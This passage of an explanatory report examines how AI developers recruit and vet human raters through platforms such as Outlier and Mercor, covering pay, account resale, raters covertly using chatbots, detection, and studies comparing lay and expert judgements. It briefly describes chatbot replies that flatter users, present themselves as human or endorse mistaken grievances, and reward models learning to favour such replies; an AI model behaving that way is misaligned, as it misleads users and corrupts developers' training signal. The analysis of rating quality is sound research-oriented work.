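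When a developer leaves a vendor, it loses raters who have learned its guidelines, and those raters may lose work. A developer that employs its raters avoids this problem, though its staff can still take what they know elsewhere. On the application form for its *Pure Math Tutor* job, xAI asks whether candidates currently work for any of several named companies and tells them they may not work for xAI and a competitor at the same time. This rule wouldn't stop a tutor from joining a competitor after a six-month contract ends.

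### Whether staff produce better ratings

None of these accounts compares the quality of ratings by a developer's staff with that of ratings by contractors. Grok's performance can't show whether staff rate better, because it depends on much more than the tutors. Comparing xAI's physicists with a vendor's part-time employees wouldn't be enough either, since a physicist paid $100 an hour and a generalist paid $14.60 differ in education and pay as well as employer.

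To compare these arrangements fairly, a developer would have to find people with similar knowledge, assign them at random to a staff job, a vendor or a platform, and give them all the same pairs of responses to rate, including some with known right answers. If everyone also had the same pay, time and access to researchers, the developer could tell whether employment itself makes a difference. If each group kept its usual conditions, the developer could tell which arrangement works better in practice but not why.

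The 2020 summarisation project by Stiennon and colleagues suggests that raters' working conditions may matter more than whether they are staff or contractors. Its raters were outside contractors, but they had the close contact with researchers that one might expect only staff to have, and they agreed with the researchers at a high rate.

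## How Outlier and Mercor recruit and vet experts

xAI hired specialists as staff, but a developer can also get them from a freelance platform such as Outlier or Mercor. Scale AI launched Outlier in 2023, and the platform now claims more than 900,000 registered "experts" in 52 countries, according to La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA*. Gold, in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, describes how Mercor, a San Francisco company, began as a recruitment service and already had a large stock of résumés when it turned to AI training. It hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025 for clients that have included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Mint republished. The two totals aren't comparable, because registering with Outlier doesn't guarantee any work.

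### Why developers wanted specialists

AFP (2025) explains that as models become more capable, raters need more specialised knowledge to judge them in subjects such as maths, chemistry and less common languages. A generalist could see that GPT-3 had not followed an instruction. But when both responses follow the instruction and read well, often the only important difference is their accuracy, as with the two answers about lisinopril.

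Investors also give a commercial reason. Sundeep Peechu, whose firm led Mercor's last two funding rounds, argues in El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* that text from the internet was enough to build general-purpose models, but that making models economically useful requires people to explain step by step how they do their jobs. Peechu has a financial interest in saying this, but developers' orders suggest that they agree. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Gold that the company hires most in software engineering, followed by finance, medicine and law.

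Generalists are still in demand, but the word's meaning has changed. xAI did not require its generalists to have a degree, whereas an undated Mercor advert, *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, requires either current or recent master's studies, or a bachelor's degree from a "prestigious institution" and two to three years of experience.

### Pay by profession

Pay depends heavily on profession and country. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) reports rates that Julián Posada, a researcher at Yale, found in Outlier's adverts. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* summarises Bloomberg's reporting on recruiters' adverts, without matching each rate to a platform.

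| Work | Hourly pay | Platform | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | Up to $400 | Not specified | PYMNTS |
| Dermatologist | Up to $250 | Mercor | Mint |
| Physician in the United States | Up to $180 | Outlier | Infobae |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | Not specified | PYMNTS |
| Poet | Up to $150 | Mercor | Mint |
| Software engineer | Up to $120 | Not specified | PYMNTS |
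| Generalist | $50 to $60 | Mercor | Mercor |
| Video editor | Up to $45 | Mercor | Mint |
| Journalist in the United States | $17 to $35 | Outlier | Nieman Lab |
| Swahili speaker in Tanzania | Up to $12.50 | Outlier | Infobae |
| Tagalog speaker in the Philippines | Up to $7.50 | Outlier | Infobae |

Most of these figures are advertised maximums. Mercor puts its average at about $90 an hour, but El Cronista reports that some of its generalists barely earn the minimum wage. In August 2026 the company said it paid 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That comes to about $133 a day each, or an hour and a half of work at the average rate, so for most contractors this is probably a side job. The income can also be unreliable. Cory Clark, a photojournalist in Philadelphia, stopped looking for freelance assignments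 to work for Outlier, then struggled to find projects there and had to take another part-time job.

### From a recruiter's message to Outlier's first tasks

In December 2024 an Outlier recruiter contacted Carla McCanna through Handshake, a job site that her university hosted. She had just finished a master's degree in journalism and had no experience in data work. The recruiter wrote that her skills suited a "writing expert" role, Nieman Lab reports. Others saw a post on LinkedIn or heard about Outlier from a colleague. A recruiter can learn from an honest job-site profile what somebody has studied, but not how well they would judge a chatbot.

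Signing up for Outlier mostly establishes who the contributor is and how to pay them. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* reports that contributors give a name, address and phone number, confirm the number through a link, supply identity and tax documents, and set up a payment account. Their Outlier account is then "ready to task". None of these steps tests knowledge of a subject or confirms a degree. The account traders AlgorithmWatch contacted mentioned separate maths, physics and chemistry accounts, so Outlier does seem to sort people by subject. A subject test would be the obvious way to do this, but its reliability would depend on the questions and on who marked the answers.

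In Outlier's standard task, a rater compares two responses and justifies the choice in writing. A Spanish mathematician told La Nación about a harder version, in which he gets a topic and must write a prompt that causes an error in at least one of the two responses. He then scores both for following instructions, accuracy, register and formatting before he picks the better one. This task partly tests subject knowledge, since a rater who can't recognise an error can't tell when the prompt has worked. But such a rater might also report an error that isn't there, and only a reviewer who knew the subject would notice.

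Eliza Partika, the journalist who scored chats in half-hour blocks, needed no special knowledge to check a cover letter against a job description. But chats often drifted into literature, maths or health. When a user asked about Hamlet's soliloquy, she had to check that the analysis fitted current thinking on it. Other contributors compared the work to spot-checking an article, mainly for figures, names and stated facts. A rater working this way would probably catch a wrong dose of lisinopril, because the figure can be looked up. The rater is less likely to notice a dangerous omission, such as when an answer gives a pregnant woman the right dose but doesn't warn her that the drug can harm the fetus.

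### Mercor's interview by an AI system

Mercor's applicants submit a résumé and then do a video interview with an AI system. Those who pass take skills tests and practical exercises for a particular project, El Cronista reports. For the generalist job, the interview lasts three minutes and is meant to assess research and reasoning skills. A short paid assessment follows.

Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida, described a family she had helped. The system prompted her for more detail, such as more about the parent, much as her human supervisors would have done. She was working on her first tasks two weeks later. Follow-up questions are a decent test of experience because it is hard to prepare invented details for all of them, but three minutes leaves time for only a few. A doctor could also describe a patient convincingly without knowing the usual starting dose of lisinopril.

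An applicant could also read out answers from a chatbot on the same computer. Screen sharing would expose this, but Mercor says it requires only a small percentage of applicants to share their screens.

The interview may also measure things that have little to do with expertise. Bianet reports, without giving a source, that platforms' AI interviewers note "ums" and words per minute, and treat cadence, enunciation and pacing as signs of logical thinking. If this is right, a chemist who is nervous or speaks English as a third language could lose marks for reasons unrelated to their knowledge of chemistry. On Reddit, some people with doctorates who had failed to get a contract said they could see no pattern in who succeeded.

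The project test is the step most likely to show whether an applicant knows the subject. OpenAI and Meta published the pass marks for their tests, but Mercor's advert doesn't give a pass mark or describe the questions.

Successful applicants then sign a contract, which can put off some experts. Laura Kittel, an academic, took hers to mean that a client could use her existing and future papers without paying royalties. When she tried to amend it, an AI assistant called Melvin replied by email that no changes were possible. Mercor told the Journal that the terms cover only material that contractors choose to use in a project. Contractors must also install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using chatbots to do the rating.

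### What a 1 to 2% acceptance rate means

Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of its global talent pool, according to Bianet. If the 30,000 contractors it hired in 2025 were 1% to 2% of that year's applicants, between 1.5 million and 3 million people applied. That may be true, but the "talent pool" could also include people who uploaded a résumé and went no further. Mercor also pays $250 for a successful referral, which encourages contractors to post its jobs widely on LinkedIn. More applicants for the same number of places would lower the acceptance rate, even if the standard stayed the same.

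A low acceptance rate also doesn't mean that the people accepted can do the work. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a medical project and 100 of them could judge clinical answers well. If Mercor accepted 10 of those 100 and 9 of the other 900, it could truthfully report an acceptance rate of 1.9%, even though nearly half of the people it accepted couldn't do the job.

### How a doctor's rubric works

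Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford, is one of Mercor's experts. She told Gold that she bases her questions on real cases from her two decades in primary and emergency care. Some are from a patient's point of view, such as whether a child with a cough or fever needs to see a doctor. Others use the jargon that a physician would see on an intake form. When a response is misleading, alarmist or unsafe, she writes a better one.

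Mercor's experts consult others in their field, write a rubric and grade responses against it. The developer then trains the model to earn high grades. A simple rubric for the lisinopril question might look like this, with invented points:

| Criterion | Points available | Response A, 10 mg | Response B, 40 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 10 milligrams once a day as the usual starting dose for an adult | 5 | 5 | 0 |
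| Says that some patients, such as those taking a diuretic, need a lower starting dose | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Suggests less salt or more exercise | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 1 |

Someone with no medical knowledge can apply this rubric. Using it, the generalist who preferred Response B for its headings would give that response 1 point out of 9.

This can save a developer a lot of money, because training often involves scoring many responses to the same prompt. If a doctor earning $180 an hour spent ten minutes on each of 1,000 responses, it would cost $30,000. If the doctor spent an hour writing a rubric instead, it would cost $180 plus the cost of grading. But most of this rubric would be useless for a question about asthma, so the developer needs experts to keep writing new ones.

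However, a rubric covers only what its author thought of. An answer that gave the right starting dose but told the patient to take a double dose after missing one would score at least as well as Response A. A doctor who read the answer would notice the bad advice, but a generalist with the rubric might not. If the doctor who wrote the rubric got the dose wrong, every grader would repeat the mistake. The author can reduce both risks by consulting colleagues, although doctors don't always agree on what a good answer should contain.

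Rubrics also work less well where experts' tastes differ. Mercor hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon, a humour magazine, to write rubrics that would make a model funnier. Foody said this was difficult because people disagree about what is funny, and that Mercor needed experts who understood how humour varies from place to place.

Some projects divide the work between teams. Kozak's team of 40 writes prompts about fictional cases, such as a request for the developmental history of a pupil who needs an individual education plan. The case file includes interviews with the parents and the pupil, school records and a medical report. A different team reviews the model's responses. If those reviewers are also social workers, or have a good rubric, dividing the work shouldn't do much harm. It may help, because the reviewers don't share the prompt writer's assumptions about the case.

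### When the work doesn't match the expertise

Several of Mercor's contractors do work that fits their training. Melania Poonacha, an internal medicine physician, has asked a model to interpret laboratory results and assessed its answers. Peter Valdes-Dapena, who lost his job as an automotive journalist after more than 20 years, spends 20 to 30 hours a week criticising AI-written news articles. In CBS News' *Artificial intelligence and the future of work*, the music producer Robbie Hiser describes giving feedback on two versions of the same lyric. But these people spoke to reporters under their own names, which contractors who are unhappy with their assignments may be less willing to do.

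Other contractors' tasks match their skills less closely. Katie Williams applied to Mercor for what looked like a video editing job, and has spent about six months describing what happens in video clips and rating AI-generated videos. Editing skills may help with the ratings, but the descriptions hardly require them. The Spanish mathematician who worked for Outlier had also done programming and Spanish-language tasks. He was presumably well able to judge Spanish, and many mathematicians can program, so this is less worrying than giving him a medical question would be.

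Raters who need the money for rent have a strong reason to attempt unfamiliar tasks, even if the instructions allow skipping them. The mathematician's account appeared alongside a study of 35 European Outlier contributors by the research groups DiPLab and Reversing.Works. Many of the contributors got between 70% and 100% of their income from the platform. They averaged €1,214 a month, but some made over €4,000 and others barely €100. The sample is small and probably not representative, but the same pressure plausibly exists elsewhere.

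### Less time and more raters

Even a well-matched expert can do poor work if working conditions get worse. A freelance communications expert whom Bianet calls Victoria passed an automated interview and joined a project for a leading AI lab. Bianet doesn't name the platform. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time for each task, and she earned nothing for tasks that ran over, so she had a reason to check less carefully.

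The project's workforce also tripled. Victoria went from billing 20 hours a week to billing three hours in total over her last two weeks. If the amount of work had stayed the same, tripling the workforce would have cut her share to about seven hours a week, so either there was less work or other people were faster. She said tasks disappeared within seconds. Under that system, most of the work goes to whoever clicks first, and a careful specialist who is still checking the previous answer misses the next task.

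When a project triples in size, at least two-thirds of its raters are new and have not yet learned the guidelines. Victoria's colleagues tried to ask about faulty tasks and changes to the instructions, but team leads rarely replied, and some had "No DMs!" on their profiles.

Other workers described similar experiences. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 for The Verge, and almost all described growing demands, less time per task and falling pay, according to Infobae. A designer labelled videos for Meta at $21 an hour until the project ended, and days later the same work came back under another name at $16. In a passage that Longreads reproduces, Dzieza writes that people can earn decent money if they are fast and lucky, have the right expertise, and satisfy each platform's "mysterious recipe of productivity metrics".

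### Whether the expert is the person doing the work

This vetting doesn't work if the person who passed it hands the account to someone else. AlgorithmWatch found Facebook and WhatsApp groups whose members offered to buy, sell or share Outlier accounts. Outlier pays according to the contributor's country, which gives people in lower-paid countries a reason to buy accounts from higher-paid ones. One seller asked $70 for an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour, so a buyer could recover the price in two hours.

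AlgorithmWatch's reporters never obtained a working account. They paid that seller $100, got nothing, and gave up when he asked for another $50. In a separate attempt, a man with a Kenyan phone number began opening an Outlier account with a Spanish number the reporters had supplied, using a proxy service to appear to be in Spain. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification. This check would have blocked the man if he had been acting alone, but not if a Spanish resident had uploaded their own document and let him do the work.

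Other people said they already had such arrangements. One man in Kenya said he did tasks in English on a Canadian's account for half the pay, using his knowledge of maths, chemistry and biology. Another said he ran a team that could work on maths, physics and chemistry accounts, but that Outlier had blocked 40 of his. These people were advertising their services and may have exaggerated, though some sent screenshots. If he was telling the truth, the blocked accounts suggest that the practice is real and that Outlier catches a good deal of it.

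Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification before getting work, and that it uses behavioural signals and fraud detection. It didn't directly answer whether it could be sure that the people who sign up are the ones who do the tasks.

A substitute may do the job as well as the account holder, or better. Someone in Nairobi who is good at maths, for example, may rate a proof better than the Italian whose account he uses. But the developer can't know that, because any degree or test result on file belongs to the Italian. The problem is more serious in medicine, where a licence is supposed to be part of what the developer is paying for.

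### Removal and the legal disputes

Infobae reports that Outlier's terms let it close an account immediately, without warning and for any reason, and delay or suspend payment while it investigates. Outlier can therefore remove impostors quickly, but it can just as quickly remove an honest expert whose ratings a less knowledgeable reviewer has marked down. On Victoria's project, people worried openly that they could lose their place over one badly rated task. Raters who fear removal are unlikely to tell a team lead that a rubric is wrong.

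*Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Ciraolo, 2026) covers a report that accuses Outlier of attracting people with false promises of flexible, well-paid work, then underpaying and tracking them. Scale AI and other defendants have agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims in California over unpaid wages and expenses. They deny breaking the law and maintain that the workers were independent contractors. The judge had given the settlement preliminary approval but had not made a final ruling by 17 November 2026.

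Mercor faces similar claims in a Texas lawsuit, which accuses it of misclassifying lawyers, doctors and engineers as contractors while setting their rates, controlling their hours, monitoring their screens and deducting time from their pay. In April 2026 workers also sued over an earlier security breach that exposed recorded interviews, facial data and screenshots of their computers. El Cronista reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely after a data leak.

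The platforms therefore have a legal reason not to supervise their experts too closely, as do developers that want to avoid becoming joint employers. But closer supervision might help the platforms check who is doing the work.

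## Raters who let chatbots do the rating

Even when the person a platform vetted is the one doing the work, they may have a chatbot do the rating. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published in September by the news site 404 Media, that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for this.

### The dismissals among OpenAI's contractors

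Cox gives no total, but two of the three contractors he spoke to, who worked on various OpenAI projects, said that people had lost work for using AI. One said it happened "all the time" and that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. According to an internal document, some projects have more than 10,000 contractors, so "tons" could still be a small percentage. Another contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a dismissal letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

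Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, OpenAI gave no detailed public reply in the article. Mercor's statement makes the dismissals easy to believe, but nobody outside the companies can tell how many there were.

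Cox had described one of OpenAI's rating projects a week earlier, in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026). Hundreds of contractors read real users' conversations with ChatGPT. They summarise what the user wants, then rate and critique a set of responses, checking for flattery and for replies in which ChatGPT presents itself as human, among other things. Mercor organises the work through a recruitment firm, Crossing Hurdles, and one reviewer in North America earned more than $50 an hour, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*.

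Cox does not say whether any of the dismissed contractors worked on Project Lily, but a chatbot could do every stage of it in seconds. A contractor who pastes a conversation into another company's chatbot may also share personal information with that company. OpenAI tries to remove such information before contractors see the conversation, but admits that some gets through.

### How many people do it

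The best-known early estimate comes from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023). Around 1 June 2023, the researchers paid workers on Mechanical Turk $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. They got 46 distinct summaries from 44 people. To find out which came from a chatbot, they trained a classifier on summaries by ChatGPT and on summaries people had written for a 2019 study.

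The classifier labelled 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as synthetic at a 50% probability threshold, and 15 (33%) at a 98% threshold. The published estimate of 33% to 46% comes from these two thresholds and leaves out the uncertainty from such a small sample, which widens the range to between 20% and 61%.

The classifier had been right about 99% of the texts in its own test, and the researchers also recorded keystrokes as a check. Workers had pasted something into 41 of the summaries, but many had copied phrases from the abstract, so pasting alone is little evidence that they used a chatbot. The other five workers typed everything, and the classifier, at its stricter setting, labelled all five summaries as human. This is reassuring but not strong evidence, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 30% of human summaries would still label all five as human about one time in six.

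A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task with 168 workers on Prolific and again estimated that about a third had used a language model. So the first result probably wasn't due to the small sample or the platform.

Neither study covered rating, though. Summarising a medical abstract is tedious work that a chatbot can do easily, while choosing between two responses takes one click, so raters may have less to gain from using a chatbot. But many rating forms ask for written reasons, which a chatbot can produce as easily as a summary. Chatbots have also become far better and more familiar since 2023. The share of raters using them in 2026 could be well above or below a third.

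New Scientist's 2026 article *People training new AI models admit they just get chatbots to do it* relies on anonymous workers' testimony, as summarised in HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. The summary mentions no survey or percentage, so the article doesn't settle how common the practice is. The testimony is more useful for showing why people do it. A worker called Carol began by asking a language model to check her work against the guidelines, because she was terrified of losing her income. After that it became easier to put everything through a model. Another, called Alice, blamed short contracts and poor pay, and said that companies wanting good data should offer good contracts.

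Low pay can't be the whole reason raters use chatbots if contractors on $50 an hour do it too, but job insecurity may matter even at that rate. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026) describes a Mercor contractor, Katya, whose first project stopped two days after she started and was then cancelled. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, with 45 minutes between signing the contract and the introductory meeting. She accepted, and worked until she had to sleep. Whether or not Katya used a chatbot, someone rating chatbot conversations late at night, after losing one project without warning, has an obvious reason to want help.

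### The doctor's licence and the chatbot's judgement

Degrees, licences and test results don't guarantee that raters will use their own knowledge. If a doctor pastes the lisinopril pair into a chatbot and copies its verdict, the developer's records still show a rating by a licensed doctor, even though the doctor didn't use any medical knowledge to produce it. Better selection doesn't prevent this, because the doctor is qualified. As Veselovsky and colleagues point out about crowd work generally, the developer could have asked a language model directly, probably for less money.

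The verdict may well be correct. Most current chatbots can probably give the usual starting dose of lisinopril, so a chatbot would judge this pair better than a generalist who prefers responses with headings. On Prolific, the summaries that the classifier labelled synthetic kept 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31% for those it labelled human.

Developers hire doctors largely for questions that models still get wrong, and a chatbot's rating is least useful on those questions. If a response leaves out an important warning that chatbots tend to omit, a chatbot grading the response may overlook it too, and the doctor who would have noticed has not read the response.

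### What enters the data

Reward models learn from the recorded choice, whoever or whatever made it. Covert chatbot use therefore mixes a model's preferences with people's and labels them all human. Say that 70% of people would prefer a frank reply to a flattering one, but that chatbots would choose the frank reply only 20% of the time. (These numbers are invented, and some chatbots may dislike flattery more than people do.) The score gap follows from the recorded preference, as in the earlier lisinopril example:

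| Ratings that secretly come from chatbots | Recorded preference for the frank reply | Score gap in favour of the frank reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.85 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 40% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | −0.41 |

At 40%, the reward model learns nothing from this pair about whether people like flattery, and at 60% it learns the opposite of the truth. If the contractors use ChatGPT, OpenAI's product is helping to grade its own replies, and any faults it fails to detect in them will go unpenalized.

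When raters use a chatbot's answers, the usual agreement statistics can rise even if the ratings are no more accurate. If raters each pick the better of two responses 75% of the time and make independent mistakes, two of them agree on about 63% of response pairs. If half of them instead take their answers from the same chatbot, which is also right 75% of the time and gives everyone the same answer, any two who use it always agree. This raises agreement across the whole group to about 72%, while accuracy stays at 75%.

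Real raters use different chatbots, and the same chatbot can give different ratings to the same response, so the effect would be smaller. But the Prolific study found that chatbots make people's work more alike. On its measure of similarity, the summaries labelled synthetic scored 45.6 and those labelled human 27.1. Filtering makes the problem worse if it keeps the ratings closest together, as NVIDIA's did, because a specialist's rating looks like the outlier when it differs from several ratings copied from a chatbot.

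A more dramatic worry is model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output get steadily worse. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told New Scientist that this is the worst case and probably isn't happening, since even 10% human data can prevent it. The danger is also more direct for written examples than for ratings, because a developer can train a model to imitate a written answer word for word, while a rating is only used to train it to favour some of its own responses over others. Katya's first project had people write such examples, along with detailed criteria for them.

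Raters who don't use AI don't necessarily think about their ratings either. A contractor who had worked on models for several companies told Cox that they either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst. Deliberately picking the worst response does more harm than choosing at random, and usually more than submitting the choice of a chatbot asked to pick the best.

### Detection and monitoring

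Vendors can try to recognise a chatbot's writing. One document that Cox obtained tells reviewers not to use detection software such as GPTZero, because it is unreliable. That advice was sensible at least in 2023, when GPTZero recognised only six of the ten ChatGPT summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues gave it. Their own classifier did much better because they had trained it on that exact task, using examples from the chatbot that workers were most likely to use. A vendor would need to train a new classifier for each project and update it as chatbots changed. Because the classifier would only detect chatbot writing, it would still miss a rater who asks a chatbot which response is better and then writes the reasons unaided.

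Reviewers on OpenAI projects instead look for repetitive words, too many em dashes and suspiciously fast work. Alice said that raters can easily remove these signs by telling the chatbot to avoid them, so only careless people get caught. One contractor said that colleagues often post examples on Slack and ask whether they are AI, and that the answer is usually yes. But the people answering have no way to check, so it is unclear how often they are right.

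Vendors can also monitor the rater's computer, as Mercor does with time-tracking software. Bob, another worker in New Scientist's article, broke Outlier's rules by using AI and was then promoted to a job that included catching others. He checked screenshots that a program called Hubstaff took at random moments, according to passages from the article in a forum thread started by Infrapink. Some showed ChatGPT open in other tabs, or folders whose names revealed that people were using AI. The screenshots would not have shown AI use on a phone. Bob said managers' attitudes ranged from mild tolerance to an outright ban.

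The best evidence on prevention comes from the second part of the Prolific study. Veselovsky and colleagues divided 720 workers at random among nine versions of the summarising task. Some versions asked workers not to use a chatbot, and some made it harder by showing the text as an image or disabling copy and paste:

| | No obstacle | Text shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
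| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request not to use a chatbot | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

The percentages are the classifier's estimates of the share of workers who used a language model. A direct request combined with either obstacle cut use by over 40%, but about one worker in six still used one. The obstacles would be weaker now that chatbots can read images well. Disabling copy and paste also removes the evidence that copying would leave.

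Asking workers afterwards whether they used a chatbot doesn't work well either. The researchers identified 31 workers who finished impossibly fast or pasted in traces of ChatGPT's web page, and so had almost certainly used a chatbot. Only 11 of them admitted it.

Test items with known answers, the usual defence against careless raters, are even weaker because a chatbot will pass most attention checks. To catch raters who use one, a vendor would need questions that chatbots get wrong and good raters get right. Such questions are expensive to write and go out of date with each new model.

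### False accusations

Strict enforcement also hurts honest raters. Suppose 1,000 of a project's 10,000 contractors secretly use chatbots. If reviewers catch 60% of them and wrongly accuse 5% of the other 9,000, they accuse 600 guilty people and 450 innocent ones, so 43% of the accused are innocent.

A second review helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first's. At the same error rates, 360 guilty people and about 23 innocent ones would fail both reviews, and the innocent share of those who failed would drop to 6%. But a journalist who has always liked em dashes will use them in the second sample too, and somebody who writes repetitive, formal English as a second language will write that way again. OpenAI tells its reviewers to judge the overall pattern and not a single clue, which is a good rule, but several clues may all come from one person's ordinary style.

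Reviewers must also not tell contractors why they are under suspicion, since that would make chatbot use easier to hide. This is a reasonable way to catch people, but innocent contractors can't answer evidence they haven't seen. Mercor says it removes people once it has "confirmed" AI use, but it didn't explain to Cox what counts as confirmation. An honest specialist could write more clumsily or work more slowly to avoid suspicion, which wouldn't improve the ratings.

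### Help that the developer chooses

Veselovsky and colleagues warn against treating all use of language models as cheating, because some tasks may benefit from it. OpenAI sometimes tells contractors to use AI. Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI ζητά από συνεργάτες να ανεβάζουν πραγματική εργασία*, which summarises a Wired article, reports that OpenAI asked contractors on a separate project to upload real documents from their past and present jobs, and pointed them to a ChatGPT tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" for removing confidential details first. These contractors were preparing files rather than judging responses.

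A developer could give raters something like the fact-checking assistant described in FAR.AI's talk. A rater might first choose between the two lisinopril responses without help, then read the assistant's report and its source, then confirm or change the choice. The developer would have both judgements and know which model had helped, so it could measure whether the help made raters more accurate. When a rater uses a chatbot secretly, the developer has only the final choice and believes that a person made it.

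Carol first used a chatbot to check her work against the guidelines, and the developer could easily build that use into the rating software. This might remove one reason raters hide their chatbot use. Raters could still come to accept whatever the assistant suggests, and the developer would again be collecting a model's opinions under people's names. The developer could test for this by occasionally having the assistant report the wrong dose and counting how many raters open the source and notice.

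## Experiments on what unqualified raters reward

Raters who do their own work carefully can still choose the worse response if they don't know the subject. To measure how often this happens, researchers have given the same responses to experts and to lay raters (people with no training in the subject). The lay raters did about as well as the experts on some tasks, but on others they overlooked a fault or even preferred the response that had it.

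### Emotional support

The most informative recent comparison is *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), which studied chatbots that comfort people. In the study, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 replied to about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It answered each post three times, once without special instructions, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist. The researchers checked whether the replies soothed the user, reframed the situation, or endorsed the user's own account of what went wrong and who was to blame. Endorsement is sometimes appropriate, but it can reinforce a mistaken grievance.

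According to two AI graders, the friend and therapist replies both soothed more than the default ones. The friend replies also endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist replies did the opposite.

For the human comparison, 94 American adults from Prolific each read one post and its three replies, without knowing that a model had written the replies. They marked which behaviours each reply contained and rated how helpful and desirable it was. Two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme marked 60 of the same replies.

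| Behaviour | Lay majority saw it when both clinical raters did | Lay majority saw none when neither clinical rater did | Agreement between the clinical raters (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% | 0.80 |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% | 0.69 |
| Endorsing | 60% | 86% | 0.40 |

The 60% for endorsement is 18 of 30 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. But these cases were fairly clear, since both clinical raters had marked them, and the lay raters had a description of what to look for. Raters who only have to pick the better reply would presumably notice less.

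Endorsement seems hard to judge even with clinical training, since the two clinical raters agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.40. The average lay rating agreed with the average clinical rating about as well (0.41), but averaging removes individual quirks, which makes the lay raters look better here. Single lay raters hardly agreed with one another at all (0.08).

On a scale from 0 to 4, lay raters gave the friend replies 2.87 for helpfulness, the therapist replies 2.78 and the default replies 2.73. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn almost nothing about endorsement, so it would neither encourage nor discourage it. That is less harmful than rewarding endorsement, but it wouldn't help a developer who wanted to reduce it.

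*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that in 48% of the conversations where experts judged a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the other person's feelings or showed understanding. One careless crowdworker is enough to put a conversation in that 48%, so the share of individual crowdworkers who misread the replies was probably lower.

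### Medicine and fiction

The evidence on medical answers is limited. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) found that lay people could be satisfied with and persuaded by answers that physicians rated low in accuracy.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) compared ratings from ten laypeople with those from five physicians, most of them still in specialist training. The laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians rated them more accurate and complete. They trusted Gemini's answers more when the physicians rated them more accurate. With so few raters, it is hard to say which pattern is typical.

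The ChatGPT result may have arisen because a complete answer about lisinopril has to mention diuretics, pregnancy and kidney disease, and each addition makes the answer harder to read. Lay raters who reward clarity could therefore train a chatbot to leave out warnings that a doctor would want to keep.

Trained and general readers can have opposite preferences in fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers chose between excerpts written by humans and by AI models. When the models were given only a prompt, the trained readers favoured the human excerpts six to eight times as strongly as the AI ones. General readers leaned towards the AI on writing quality, choosing its excerpt 50% to 62% of the time, depending on the model.

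The general readers agreed with one another on quality barely more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.08 against 0.41 for the trained readers. Yet across hundreds of general readers, the combined choices clearly favored the AI.

This verdict was not obviously wrong. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) identified a group of mostly lay readers who valued readability and a rich vocabulary, both reasonable things to want from a story. A developer selling a writing assistant to the general public might sensibly prefer their judgement to that of 28 specialists.

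An expert's advantage can also disappear as models improve. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that the gap between expert and lay judges on quality shrank from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7 after researchers trained the AI further on books by particular authors. Both groups then preferred the AI's writing. The extra training may have removed the clichés and awkward phrases that experts had used to recognise AI text. Requiring a qualification helps a developer only while the model still makes mistakes that unqualified raters tend to miss.

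### Confident wording and factual errors

The studies of fiction involve taste, but factual errors don't depend on the reader. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides such errors. They had five chat models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions made some responses authoritative and persuasive, and others cautious and uncertain.

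Crowdworkers from Prolific, all native English speakers with perfect approval records, marked errors in the responses. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves. Leaving out responses in which the model refused to answer, the two groups found factual errors at these rates:

| Tone of the response | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
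| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

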